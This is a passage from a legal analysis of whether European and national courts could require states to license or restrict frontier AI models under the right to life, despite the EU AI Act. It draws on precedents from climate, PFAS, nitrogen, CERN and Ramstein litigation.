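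Even where the presumption applies, an applicant can rebut it by showing that protection was manifestly deficient in the particular case. In 2021, the court found such a deficiency after France had surrendered a man to Romania under a European arrest warrant despite solid evidence of inhumane prison conditions there.

The presumption would probably cover a state's failure to require a licence, because the AI Act leaves the state no choice. The precedents concern states' actions rather than their failure to pass laws, but it would be odd to protect a state that obeys an EU command and not one that obeys an EU prohibition. Claimants would find it hard to prove a manifest deficiency as long as Chapter V requires companies to mitigate systemic risks and the Commission can withdraw a model. They would have a better case if the Commission did nothing despite clear evidence that a model endangered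 lives.

The presumption would not excuse poor emergency planning or a failure to share evidence with the AI Office, because the state can choose how to act in both areas. Wewerinke-Singh (2025), in *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, makes a similar point about climate policy, on which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland in 2024. Urgenda shows that a state can meet EU standards and still violate the ECHR, at least where those standards are only a minimum.

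### Foto-Frost and the objection to Urgenda

A national court may not declare the AI Act invalid, even if it concludes that the Act violates the right to life by preventing states from protecting people. In Foto-Frost (1987), the Commission had decided that customs had to collect duty on binoculars that a German company had already imported from East Germany. A Hamburg court doubted that the decision was lawful. The Court of Justice held that national courts may confirm that an EU act is valid, but only the Court of Justice may declare one invalid. Otherwise, the same act could apply in one member state and not in another.

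A national court that considers an EU act invalid must refer the question of validity to the Court of Justice, even if its own judgment is open to appeal. Claimants who fail the Plaumann test can therefore challenge the AI Act's validity indirectly through a national case, and the two-month deadline for direct actions does not normally prevent this.

Besselink argues that the Dutch Supreme Court violated Foto-Frost in Urgenda by not asking the Court of Justice first. The national target of 20% came from EU legislation, so by holding that it violated the ECHR, the court in effect condemned the EU target too. The usual reply is that the EU target was only a minimum and left the Netherlands free to do more. Besselink answers that even a minimum must respect fundamental rights.

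That answer does not fully address the reply. An EU-wide minimum can be lawful even if a particular country owes its residents more, because that country can comply with both. But if the ECHR required a licence for frontier AI and the AI Act forbade one, the Netherlands could not comply with both, and a court could not order the licence without depriving the Act of its effect. Besselink's objection is therefore much stronger against an AI judgment modelled on Urgenda than against Urgenda itself.

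### A draft reference to the Court of Justice

A court that refers a question must describe the dispute and explain why it needs the answer. A Dutch court could state that a foundation is asking for better protection against catastrophic risk from AI, and that the evidence shows a real and serious threat to life. It would add that the State considers a licence impossible under EU law. It could then ask:

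1. Do Article 1(2)(e) and Chapter V of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, read in the light of Articles 2 and 7 of the Charter, allow a member state to require authorisation before a provider releases a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, if this is necessary to protect the lives of its population?
2. If not, may a member state temporarily restrict such a model where there is strong evidence of a serious threat to life and the Commission has not used its powers under Articles 92 and 93 of the Regulation?
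3. If the answer to both questions is no, is Chapter V valid in the light of Articles 2 and 7 of the Charter?

The questions refer to the Charter because the Court of Justice no longer tests EU legislation directly against the ECHR, as Besselink notes. Article 2 of the Charter protects the right to life, and Article 7 protects private and family life. Under Article 52(3), these rights have at least the same meaning as those in Articles 2 and 8 ECHR.

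### The likely answers

The Court of Justice would probably answer no to the first question. The claimants' best argument would be that Chapter V does not mention licences. If EU legislation has two possible meanings, courts must choose the one compatible with the Charter. In La Quadrature du Net, the Court accepted that Charter rights can require public authorities to protect people. The Commission could reply that the Act already protects life through providers' duties and the Commission's powers to restrict models. If the Court agreed, it would have no reason under the Charter to prefer the reading that permits national licences.

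Melloni (2013) also supports the Commission. Spain wanted to apply its own constitution's stricter standard before surrendering a man convicted in his absence in Italy. Article 53 of the Charter provides that the Charter does not reduce the protection national constitutions offer. The Court still held that Spain could not apply a higher standard where EU law had settled the conditions for surrender, because doing so would undermine the primacy and uniformity of EU law.

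Even if the AI Act set only a minimum standard, the Charter would not oblige the Netherlands to exceed it. In TSN (2019), the Court considered Finnish collective agreements that gave workers more paid leave than the four weeks EU law guarantees. It held that the Charter did not apply to the extra days, because they were a matter for national law. To establish a duty to go beyond the Act, the claimants would have to rely on the ECHR.

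The second question has a somewhat better chance. In 1964, Luxembourg and Belgium defended an unlawful charge on imported dairy products by arguing that the Council had failed to adopt common rules in time. The Court rejected the defence because member states may not take the law into their own hands. But in a 1981 fishing case, it accepted that states could adopt urgent conservation measures while the Council was deadlocked, provided they acted as trustees of the common interest and cooperated with the Commission.

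A Dutch court could cite the fishing case if a dangerous model was on the market and the Commission was slow to react. But in that case the Council had left a gap in the rules, whereas the AI Act gives the Commission a full set of powers. The Netherlands would also be acting against the judgement of the Commission, with which it has to cooperate. The Court might allow a short national measure in an extreme emergency, but probably not a permanent licensing system.

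On the third question, the Court would very probably uphold Chapter V, because the Court gives EU lawmakers broad discretion on complex technical matters. It has struck down EU legislation for interfering too much with fundamental rights, as it did with the Data Retention Directive in 2014, but AI claimants would argue that the Act protects people too little. Besselink doubts that the Court would have ruled against even the 20% climate target, because the European Court of Human Rights had no case law on the exact figure. AI claimants also lack such case law, and they have no figure to rely on.

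A judgment against Chapter V would also be difficult to put into effect. The Court can remove a provision but cannot write a clause permitting stricter national rules. If it annulled the whole chapter, the member states could legislate again, but the existing duties for frontier developers would disappear unless the Court kept them in force until lawmakers replaced them.

If the Court of Justice answers no, a Dutch court would normally have to abandon the idea of a licence. Besselink thinks it could in theory rely instead on Article 94 of the Dutch Constitution and apply the ECHR on its own authority. A protocol to the ECHR lets the highest Dutch courts request advisory opinions from the European Court of Human Rights, but Besselink considers such a request incompatible with EU law where a case falls within the scope of EU law. If the Dutch Supreme Court defied the Court of Justice anyway,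 the Commission could bring infringement proceedings. Companies harmed by the judgment could also claim damages from the Dutch State under Köbler (2003), in which the Court of Justice held that states are liable for manifest breaches of EU law by their highest courts.

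## What courts have ordered where EU rules already applied

Claimants have often asked Dutch and German courts for more protection from greenhouse gases, toxic chemicals and farm pollution than EU rules provided. The rulings in those cases are the best guide to how a judge would treat the same request about AI, although EU law leaves member states more freedom in those fields than Chapter V of the AI Act does. No Dutch court has yet had to choose between following the Court of Justice and protecting the right to life.

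### Urgenda and the EU target

In Urgenda, the Dutch State argued that it was already doing its part within the Union. The EU had committed to cutting emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2020. A trading system capped the emissions of power stations and large factories across Europe. For most other sources, mainly traffic, buildings and farming, the Netherlands had a binding target of 16% below 2005 levels, which it was on course to meet. When the Court of Appeal ruled in 2018, official forecasts put total Dutch emissions in 2020 at about 23% below 1990 levels.

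The Supreme Court did not accept this as a defence. Article 193 TFEU left the Netherlands free to go beyond the EU targets, so meeting them did not determine what the right to life required. The EU's own statements even supported Urgenda's case. The EU had offered to cut emissions by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts, and it had treated a cut of that size as necessary to keep warming below two degrees. Without a global deal it would cut emissions by only 20%, and nobody had shown that this was enough.

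The State also relied on the "waterbed effect". If a Dutch coal plant closes, it no longer needs its emission allowances, so a plant in another member state can buy them and emit the same amount. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because it assumed that other member states would use every allowance, while several of them were cutting emissions faster than the Netherlands. A claimant in an AI case would face a harder version of this objection, because a model that Dutch customers cannot buy would stay on sale in Belgium, and a virus that someone engineered there with its help could still spread to the Netherlands.

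Besselink argues that the Supreme Court in effect condemned an EU target without consulting the Court of Justice. This is the most serious criticism for a suit over AI. Another criticism is that the IPCC's range described developed countries as a group and did not assign 25% to the Netherlands. The Supreme Court replied that the State had not explained why a country with high emissions per person should do less than the group. The court could put the burden of explanation on the State only because the State had departed from a recognised figure.

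### Why Dutch courts do not order legislation

The rule that a Dutch court may not order the State to enact a law with particular content comes from Waterpakt, a 2003 Supreme Court decision. The EU's Nitrates Directive limits how much manure farmers may spread, and environmental groups argued that Dutch manure legislation did not comply. They asked the court to order the State to bring the legislation into line by a certain date.

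The Supreme Court refused to order the State to legislate, even assuming the State was breaking EU law. It reasoned that government and parliament make statutes together, and that whether to pass one, when, and with what content are political decisions. The Court added that EU law does not oblige national courts to give such orders, since it has its own remedies for a state that fails to implement a directive. The Commission had used one of them by suing the Netherlands over the same legislation, and it won at the Court of Justice later that year.

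Urgenda narrowed the rule by allowing orders that set a goal and leave the means open. Even if the Court of Justice decided that Chapter V permits the Dutch licence for frontier models, a Dutch court could not order parliament to introduce it. The court could only set a level of protection, which parliament might choose to achieve with a licence.

### The PFAS ruling

PFAS are a family of more than 10,000 synthetic chemicals. They repel water and grease, which makes them useful in frying pans, rainwear and firefighting foam, but they hardly break down in nature and some damage health. In October 2024, the Dutch parliament called for a ban on discharging them because people in the Netherlands take in more PFAS than the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) considers acceptable (de Jager, 2026, *PFAS*).

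Eleven organisations had already summoned the State over PFAS pollution on 24 April 2024, according to Knoops' advocaten's *Uittreksel van de dagvaarding* (2024). Five of them took the case to a hearing in December 2025. DutchNews.nl's *Environmental groups take Dutch state to court over PFAS* (2025) reports that they wanted an immediate ban on discharges. Freshfields' *Dutch Court dismisses PFAS claim against Dutch State* (2026) lists their main claims:

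- a declaration that the State was acting unlawfully because it would miss the December 2027 deadline for the EU limit on PFOS, one of the best-known PFAS, in surface water;
- an order to stop or minimise all PFAS emissions;
- the adoption into binding law of guideline values from EFSA and the RIVM, the Dutch public health institute.

The District Court of The Hague dismissed every claim on 11 February 2026. This case is the closest in the field to a suit over AI because the claimants relied on Articles 2 and 8 ECHR, the danger affected the whole population, and the EU was regulating the same products for the internal market.

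#### The European rules on chemicals

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, lets the EU restrict a substance in all member states at once. In October 2025, the EU restricted PFAS in firefighting foam, its first REACH restriction to cover the whole PFAS family. A much broader PFAS restriction is in preparation. In a Dutch senate document (Eerste Kamer, 2026), the Dutch government says it expects a decision in 2027 and that a national ban in the meantime would gain very little time.

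REACH nevertheless leaves member states more room than Chapter V of the AI Act. One clause lets them keep or adopt rules to protect workers, health or the environment without the Commission's approval, where REACH has not harmonised the manufacture, sale or use of a substance. Denmark relied on this clause to ban PFAS in textiles. A separate safeguard clause lets a member state take a provisional measure in urgent cases, and the Commission then has 60 days to approve it or require its withdrawal. If the measure amounts to a restriction and the Commission approves it, the state must propose an equivalent restriction for the whole Union within three months.

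The Dutch government had told parliament in July 2025 that it could legally ban some PFAS products or some discharges, as de Jager explains. It considered a complete ban on discharges unrealistic, because PFAS are so widespread that a ban would stop people from producing drinking water and moving soil. The State in this case could therefore have done at least part of what the claimants wanted.

#### What the court accepted

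The claimants won the first part of the argument. The court allowed the organisations to sue, by analogy with Urgenda and the European Court of Human Rights' 2024 judgment against Switzerland. According to Freshfields, it also agreed that the two human rights the claimants relied on help define what the State must do about PFAS. The district court therefore did not limit the duty in Urgenda to climate change, and an AI claimant could cite the ruling for that.

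The court then reviewed the State's policy with restraint. According to de Jager, a judge may intervene only if the legal framework cannot provide effective protection or if the State clearly fails in its duty of care. The court does not decide whether a better policy exists.

According to Freshfields, the State was working for the European restriction on PFAS, promoting alternatives, limiting the spread of PFAS through permits and the best available techniques, and reducing exposure through research, consumer information and €500 million for cleaning up pollution. The court found this policy sufficient "in light of the current state of knowledge".

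It also accepted that the State gives priority to European rules because PFAS spread across borders, products containing them circulate in the internal market, and the Union has harmonised much of chemicals law. It left the State to decide whether to take further steps of its own in the meantime, such as making the guideline values binding.

#### Where the evidence fell short

The claimants might still have won if they had shown that the existing system could not work. Since 2024, Dutch law has treated all PFAS as substances of very high concern, so companies must minimise their emissions and authorities can tighten permits. According to Taylor Wessing's *Challenging the State's PFAS policy* (2026), the claimants did not provide concrete evidence that permits and enforcement were inadequate. They mentioned a possible ban on discharges but did not support it with research or legal analysis.

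The PFOS claim failed for a different reason, although it rested on a precise European standard. EU water law allows member states to postpone the December 2027 deadline in certain circumstances, so the court could not be sure that the State would have to meet the limit by then. It therefore could not establish a future breach for an order to prevent.

The judgment is not final. Freshfields reported on 16 June 2026 that, according to public sources, the claimants had appealed. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled by early December.

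#### What follows for AI

If the appeal fails, the PFAS ruling will be the State's best precedent in a suit over AI. The judge accepted the priority of EU rules even though EU law left the Netherlands some power to act alone and the Union had not yet adopted the main restriction. For frontier models, the Union has adopted its rules, and the State can argue that it has no power to add to them. A judge in an AI case would probably also ask whether the existing system contains the necessary instruments. On paper it does, because Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act let the Commission test a model and have it withdrawn.

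But the court relied on the fact that the State was pushing for a European restriction on PFAS while using its national powers. A government that did nothing about AI at home and raised no concerns at EU level could not make that argument. The court also judged the policy by what was known about PFAS at the time, so the same policy could become unlawful as the evidence grows.

Claimants who learn from the ruling would make a narrower request and support it with more evidence. They could choose one measure within the State's power, such as screening purchases of synthetic DNA, and bring expert evidence that the existing rules leave a dangerous gap. They would need to do this early, because Dutch law requires them to register a collective claim so that other groups can join, and Taylor Wessing notes that this leaves little room to change the claim later. The court allowed the PFAS claimants'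 amendments because they did not change the core of the dispute.

Another PFAS case shows how much easier it is to enforce a rule that already applies. A company complained that PFAS from a neighbouring manufacturer of fire-extinguishing powder were settling on its land. In July 2024, the Court of Appeal of Arnhem-Leeuwarden saw grounds for ordering the manufacturer to comply with environmental law and its permit, with a penalty for each breach. De Jager points out that no health limit for PFAS in air existed and that the company had not alleged a specific health risk. It was enough that PFAS plausibly endangered the company's workers.

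### The nitrogen target

A year before the PFAS ruling, the same district court issued a strict order against the State over nitrogen pollution. This pollution comes largely from livestock farming and damages heathland, bogs and other nature reserves. The EU's Habitats Directive requires member states to prevent protected habitats from deteriorating. Dutch law also sets a target of bringing nitrogen below the harmful level on half the area of nitrogen-sensitive nature by 2030.

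The Hague District Court (Rechtbank Den Haag, 2025) ordered the State to meet this target by 31 December 2030 and to prioritize the most vulnerable areas. If the State fails, it must pay a €10 million penalty. The order took effect immediately, but the State appealed, and the case was still pending in mid-2026, according to Greenpeace Nederland's *De Natuurzaak in hoger beroep* (2026).

Greenpeace had lost a related case in June 2024, in which it relied on the directive's ban on deterioration to ask for measures within three months to protect the habitats it considered most urgent. According to a letter to parliament from the Dutch government (2024), the judge found that Greenpeace's reports did not sufficiently show that the ban required lower nitrogen levels throughout those habitats. The danger to nature was much the same in both cases, but in 2025 Greenpeace could point to a percentage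 and a date in a Dutch statute and did not have to derive them from a general European duty.

### Bonaire

Bonaire, a Caribbean island of about 26,000 people, has been part of the country of the Netherlands since 2010. Greenpeace sued the State on behalf of the island's inhabitants, arguing that the State did too little to cut emissions and to prepare the island for rising seas, heat and storms. On 28 January 2026, two weeks before the PFAS judgment, the same court largely agreed.

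The Hague District Court (2026) found that the State had violated Article 8 ECHR. It assessed all the climate measures together and concluded that they fell short of the obligations the State had accepted under the UN climate agreements. The court also found discrimination, because the State had acted later and less systematically for Bonaire than for the European Netherlands and could not adequately explain why. The State had known since at least the early 1990s that climate change would harm Bonaire sooner, and that the island's authorities lacked the staff, money and expertise to respond.

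#### The orders

The court ordered the State to do the following:

- By 28 July 2027, 18 months after the judgment, it must include absolute emission reduction targets for the whole economy in national rules, as the Dutch government's *Klimaatzaak Bonaire* (2026) confirms.
- It must disclose how much the Netherlands may still emit. The court set a date for this too, which came up in the parliamentary questions that the climate minister, Van Veldhoven-van der Meer (2026), in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Teunissen over het niet voldoen aan*, answered in September.
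- It must draw up an adaptation plan for Bonaire that it can carry out by 2030, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*.

The first order comes close to what Waterpakt forbids, since it requires the State to put something into its national rules. The court answered that it required effective and timely compliance with the UN obligations and left the State to decide exactly how. Whether this distinction holds is a question for the appeal.

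The Dutch government appealed in April. In its *Kabinetsaanpak Klimaatbeleid* (2026), it objected in particular to the court deriving obligations from the decisions of UN climate conferences. It also asked the Court of Appeal to suspend the order on national targets. On 24 November, the court mostly refused, exempting only international aviation and shipping because Greenpeace had made no claim about them, as Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026) reports. The appeal itself continues.

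A court order does not guarantee fast results either. Quell (2026) reports in *Government is not addressing Bonaire climate change ruling* that, six months after the judgment, an investigation by the public broadcaster NOS found that the government was not taking measures to comply. The minister replied to parliament that everyone, including the State, must obey court orders.

#### How much the island's status matters

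The EU treaties treat Bonaire as an overseas territory with its own association regime, so most EU law does not apply there. The European Climate Law, which commits the Union to cutting emissions by 55% by 2030 and reaching climate neutrality by 2050, is among the laws that do not apply. The court could therefore order a plan to protect the island without considering what EU law leaves member states to decide.

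The order on emissions is different, because it concerns the whole Dutch economy, to which the European Climate Law does apply. According to Dagblad010, the State argued that the 55% target is only something for an individual member state to work towards, whereas Greenpeace considers it enforceable. But even if the State is right, the Union's climate targets do not prevent a country from doing more. The district court also held that it was not decisive whether the Netherlands or the EU was doing proportionally more than other countries, since under the UN agreements each country is expected to contribute according to its means and past emissions.

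A claimant in an AI case would have neither advantage, because the AI Act applies in both Amsterdam and Berlin, and no UN agreement sets out what each country must do about frontier models. A licence that applied only on Bonaire might fall outside the AI Act, but it would protect very few people.

AI claimants might still try to rely on one part of the judgment. The State had pointed to the division of responsibilities between the government in The Hague and the island. The court answered that states are free to choose their constitutional structure but cannot use the resulting difficulties as a defence against human rights complaints. Claimants could argue that the Netherlands also chose to transfer its power over AI models to the Union. A judge would probably not accept that argument, because the government in The Hague can overcome obstacles within the Netherlands by itself but cannot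 change an EU regulation alone, and the Bosphorus presumption exists for that situation.

### Shell and the question of exhaustive rules

The case against the oil company Shell concerns whether a company that complies with EU law may have further duties under national law. In 2021, the District Court of The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those from the fuel its customers burn, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The environmental group Milieudefensie had brought the case under the general Dutch tort provision, which requires companies to observe an unwritten standard of care.

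Shell argued on appeal that EU legislation already determined what it had to do. The EU has an emissions trading system for industry, is introducing another for road fuels and buildings, and requires large companies to report on their climate plans. On 12 November 2024, the Court of Appeal in The Hague held that a company's duty goes beyond these rules. A company like Shell has its own responsibility to limit its emissions, even where no statute spells it out, and judges interpret that responsibility in light of human rights.

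Shell still won because the court could not determine how much the company had to cut its emissions. Shell already planned to reduce the emissions from its own operations by roughly as much as Milieudefensie demanded. The court found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which an individual oil and gas company should reduce its customers' emissions. The 45% was a global average for all sectors, and a company that sells gas to replace coal can increase its own emissions while reducing the world's. The court also doubted that an order would help, since other companies could take over the fuel sales Shell gave up.

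Milieudefensie took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. Shell argued at the hearing that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on a company, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts an opinion from the Advocate General, the court's independent adviser, by early 2027 and a judgment in the second or third quarter of that year. Neither appears to have been published by early December.

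Milieudefensie has started a second case, relying on the duty of care that the Court of Appeal recognised. It targets Shell's plans to extract more fossil fuels, and Milieudefensie says that Shell has an interest in 700 oil and gas fields not yet in production, according to Drimble's *Milieudefensie komt met dagvaarding in tweede zaak tegen Shell*. The claimants are now targeting a specific activity that the court could prohibit, rather than seeking a percentage that it could not derive.

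The holding that the EU's climate rules are not exhaustive would help AI claimants less than it first appears. Those rules leave room for stricter national ones, so there was little reason to read them as a ceiling on what a company owes. Under Chapter V, an AI company could argue that the Union decided what providers must do before they release a model, and that a Dutch judge may not use tort law to add a condition that the Dutch parliament could not impose. The second part of the ruling would hurt AI claimants, because nobody has calculated how much testing or security a particular developer owes, and the defendant would argue that a competitor will sell whatever it withholds.

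### The German climate programme and the carmakers

After Neubauer, the German parliament raised its emissions target for 2030 from 55% to 65% below 1990 levels. The Climate Change Act requires the government to adopt a programme of measures to reach the target. The government itself estimated that its 2023 programme left a gap of about 200 million tonnes of greenhouse gases up to 2030. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental association, sued and won in a Berlin court in May 2024.

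The Federal Administrative Court upheld that judgment in January 2026, so the government had to add measures to its programme. The government can choose the measures, but together they must be enough to reach the target. EU law did not prevent this, because the EU's own target for Germany is only a minimum.

Neubauer did not set a percentage, but parliament then chose one and the administrative courts enforced it. A modest first judgment can therefore lead to a much more specific second one. AI claimants would find this harder to repeat, because Germany has no statutory target for AI risk, and the law that lets recognised environmental associations sue without showing that their own rights are affected does not cover groups concerned about AI.

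The association's managing directors were less successful against BMW and Mercedes-Benz. They sued in their own names to stop both companies from selling new cars with combustion engines after October 2030, unless the cars were climate-neutral in use. EU emission limits for new cars, as enacted, allowed such sales until 2035. The claimants applied the freedom argument from Neubauer to companies, arguing that the carmakers would use up so much of the remaining emissions budget that everyone would face drastic restrictions later.

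Every court dismissed the claims, and the Federal Court of Justice rejected the final appeals in March 2026. No law allocates a share of Germany's remaining emissions to an individual carmaker, and the courts left any such allocation to the legislature. The German courts saw no basis for imposing an emissions limit on companies that complied with the law, whereas the Dutch Court of Appeal recognised that Shell had a duty beyond the legislation but could not quantify it.

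### What the successful orders had in common

| Case | Standard the claimants relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Urgenda, 2019 | IPCC range that the State had long accepted | Order to cut emissions by 25% |
| Nitrogen, 2025 | Target in a Dutch statute | Order to meet the target; appeal pending |
| Bonaire, 2026 | UN climate agreements and the State's better treatment of its European residents | Orders on targets, disclosure and an adaptation plan; appeal pending |
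| German climate programme, 2026 | Target in a German statute | Government must add measures |
| Shell, 2024 | Global average for all sectors | All claims dismissed; case before the Supreme Court |
| PFAS, 2026 | Scientific guideline values and an EU limit with a flexible deadline | All claims dismissed; appeal filed |
| BMW and Mercedes-Benz, 2026 | The claimants' own calculation of a fair share | All claims dismissed |

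In the cases that succeeded, the State had accepted the standard before anyone sued, in a statute, a treaty or years of its own policy. The judges could then hold the State to that standard without choosing a policy themselves. The PFAS guideline values came from respected public institutes, but that scientific authority was not enough because the State had never undertaken to make them binding. The judges in Urgenda gave the IPCC range more weight because governments, including the Dutch one, had repeatedly endorsed it at conferences.

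EU law did not forbid the result in any of the successful cases. But the PFAS claim failed even though EU law also left the State free to do more. AI claimants therefore face two separate problems, the obstacle in Chapter V and the lack of a standard, and removing the first would not solve the second.

The order for an adaptation plan on Bonaire is probably the most useful precedent for claimants. It requires the State only to prepare people for the danger, not to reduce it at its source. EU law leaves such preparation to the member states even in the European Netherlands, and it supplies part of the missing standard. EU civil protection rules require every member state to assess its disaster risks and regularly send the Commission a summary. If the Dutch assessment left out disasters caused by AI despite serious evidence, claimants could ask a court to order the State to include them and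 plan for them by a fixed date.

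## The state's duty when the danger comes from abroad

Frontier AI models come mostly from the United States and China, so a Dutch or German government sued over them would argue that it does not cause the danger and cannot stop it. Courts rejected a similar defence in the climate cases, but partly because each state had its own emissions to reduce.

### Each country's own share

In 2010, the Netherlands produced 0.42% of the world's greenhouse gases, compared with 13.19% for the United States and 21.97% for China, according to the University of Victoria's *Urgenda Foundation v. State of the Netherlands*. The State argued that an additional Dutch cut would not measurably affect global temperature. Lawyers call this the "drop in the ocean" defence.

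The Supreme Court of the Netherlands rejected the argument that one country's emissions are too small to matter. It relied on the no-harm principle of international law, under which countries must not cause each other harm. If several states pollute the same river, each is responsible for its own discharge, and the court applied the same idea to greenhouse gases. It also relied on the carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit before warming passes a given level. The court reasoned that "no reduction is negligible", because every tonne a country avoids emitting leaves more of that budget.

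The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in KlimaSeniorinnen on 9 April 2024. An association of older Swiss women, who face particular danger in heatwaves, and four of its members had sued Switzerland. Switzerland emitted 0.09% of the world's carbon dioxide in 2023, according to Reich's *Human rights as procedural due process in climate mitigation policies*, but the court held that each state has its own share of responsibility, whatever other states do. It found that Switzerland had violated Article 8 ECHR, partly because the country had never worked out how much it could still emit. Only the association won on this point, because the court did not consider the four women affected severely enough to complain individually.

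The court also made causation easier to prove. Claimants need only show that reasonable measures the state failed to take had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, not that state action would have prevented it. The judgment formally binds only Switzerland, but Reich explains that the court's interpretation affects all 46 members of the Council of Europe, including the Netherlands and Germany.

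Under the argument that each state is responsible for its own share of a danger, a state that hosts no frontier AI developer has to do little. Nobody could hold the Netherlands responsible under the no-harm principle for a model that an American company trained in Texas. France, where Mistral is based, would find it harder to deny having a share.

Climate change also differs from AI risk in that emissions add up, so a small cut prevents a small part of the harm. But one careless developer might be enough to cause an AI catastrophe, even if all the others were careful. Closing a small AI laboratory in Utrecht would therefore reduce the risk only if that laboratory could have built a dangerous model or helped someone else to build one.

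### People at home, danger from elsewhere

Claimants could reply that the ECHR protects the people on a state's territory wherever the danger starts. The case law supports this, because a state's positive obligations cover natural disasters, which no government causes. In Budayeva (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to life because the authorities had neither repaired the mudslide defences of a town in the Caucasus nor warned its residents before mudslides hit.

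The duty can also cover danger from people the state does not control. In Ilaşcu (2004), separatists with Russian support had imprisoned four men in Transdniestria, a part of Moldova that the Moldovan government did not control. The court held that Moldova still had to use the diplomatic, economic, legal and other means in its power to protect them.

KlimaSeniorinnen comes closest to the situation with AI. The claimants also complained about emissions from foreign factories that make goods for Switzerland. These matter a great deal, because Switzerland emits 4.6 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person on its own territory but 11.3 tonnes with Reich's figures for imports and international flights. The court held that the claimants were within Swiss jurisdiction because they lived in Switzerland, even though these emissions came from abroad. It treated the emissions' foreign origin as a question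 of how far Switzerland was responsible. Dutch residents could likewise argue that the Netherlands imports AI models and bears some responsibility for the demand.

The state therefore has a duty even when the danger comes from abroad, but the duty covers only what the state can do. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands stressed that the ECHR obliges states to take suitable measures, not to guarantee a result, and that this obligation may not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. It added that the State "cannot at any rate do nothing at all". The Dutch State thus does not violate the right to life by failing to give OpenAI orders it has no power to give, but it could violate that right by neglecting things it does control.

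A state can prepare for a disaster even when the danger comes from abroad. In Urgenda, however, the Court of Appeal did not accept preparation as a substitute for prevention, because the State had not shown that measures such as higher dykes could adequately prevent the worst consequences of warming. If the State itself contributes to the danger from AI, claimants could argue that an emergency plan is not enough.

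### Duarte Agostinho

On the day it decided KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights also dismissed a climate change complaint that six young people from Portugal had brought against Portugal and 32 other states, including the Netherlands and Germany. The complaint against Portugal failed because they had not gone to the Portuguese courts first.

The complaint against the other states failed because the applicants were outside those states' jurisdiction. A state normally has jurisdiction abroad only if it controls the territory or the person concerned, for example by holding someone prisoner. The applicants argued that the other states had jurisdiction because their emissions affected the applicants' lives. The court rejected this argument because it would allow almost anyone in the world to bring a complaint against any party to the ECHR.

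For AI, where the claimant lives therefore matters more than where the developer is based. A Rotterdam resident can rely on the ECHR against the Netherlands over an American model, but a Lisbon resident cannot rely on it against the Netherlands over a Dutch export licence. Nobody can use it against the United States or China, because neither is a party to the convention.

### The CERN case

The German constitutional complaint about black holes at CERN concerned danger from a foreign facility that Germany could influence but not control. The complainant, a German living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from the laboratory, wanted Germany to press for a limit on the energy of the new particle accelerator. Germany, one of CERN's 20 member states at the time, could not impose the limit itself because CERN's council usually decides by simple majority and the organisation has immunity from German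 courts.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dismissed her complaint on 18 February 2010 (BVerfG 2010), but its test for catastrophic harm is quite favourable to claimants. The greater the possible harm to life, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. The state must take suitable precautions if scientists discuss a plausible way a catastrophe could happen, or if experts cannot entirely rule one out. If the state is helping to create the risk, it must stop. People have to accept only the residual risk that lies beyond reasonable doubt.

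The test left the government considerable discretion, because the executive is responsible for weighing conflicting scientific opinions. The government must draw on the available knowledge and obtain an expert assessment, and the courts check whether it has done so. Most physicists considered the black-hole scenario refuted, and the minority said only that nobody had disproved it. The court refused to make the state disprove every warning, since people could then stop any research project by inventing a disaster it might cause.

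The court contrasted the CERN complaint with its older cases on nuclear power. In those cases, nobody disputed that radioactivity kills, and the question was whether engineers could contain it. After the Hugging Face incident, claims about AI cyberattacks increasingly resemble the nuclear cases. The claim that AI could wipe out humanity depends on more steps that experts dispute, so claimants would have to explain and support each one.

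The government can rely on its discretion only if it has assessed the risk. If it had never asked experts to examine catastrophic risk from AI, claimants could challenge that omission without asking the judges to settle the science. The most realistic order on this basis would require Germany to assess the risk. But the CERN decision came from a chamber of three judges, who left open whether the protective duty applies to danger from an international organisation that Germany belongs to.

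### The Ramstein case

In the Ramstein case, the danger came from a foreign state and threatened people outside Germany. The Yemeni complainants had lost relatives to a US drone strike in August 2012. They wanted Germany to stop the United States from using the US air base in Ramstein, in south-western Germany, for strikes in Yemen. The United States uses a satellite relay station at the base to control armed drones. US forces had told the German defence ministry about their plans for the station in 2010 and 2011, and Germany had raised no objection.

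A German appeal court partly agreed with them in 2019. It ordered Germany to take suitable steps to ensure that US drone operations through Ramstein complied with international law. AI claimants might want this kind of order because it obliges the state to check what a foreign actor does with a facility on its soil but lets the state decide how. The Federal Administrative Court reversed the order in 2020, and the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the constitutional complaint on 15 July 2025.

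As Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, explain, the Constitutional Court recognised a general mandate to protect basic human rights even where the case has links abroad. Foreigners abroad can enforce this mandate against Germany only under two conditions:

- German authorities must have made a specific contribution "of a certain weight".
- There must be a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate the rules of international law that protect life.

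The complaint failed because the court did not find a danger of systematic violations. Sources differ on how the court assessed Germany's contribution. Frau and Brunner write that it considered the relay station a sufficient link, whereas osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reports that it did not decide whether Germany was constitutionally responsible.

The German government again had wide discretion. Courts must give considerable weight to its view of whether another state is violating international law, provided it is tenable. The first court to hear the case had asked only whether the government's legal view was reasonable, according to GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021). Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) criticises the Constitutional Court for missing the chance to subject such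 views to effective judicial control.

People living in Germany probably do not have to meet the two conditions, because the court developed them for people abroad. They can still cite the court's holding that the protective duty also covers danger from another state. Complainants in Bangladesh or Nepal would have to meet both conditions and would struggle to do so, because international law has no clear rule against training or selling a powerful AI model.

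### German arms exports

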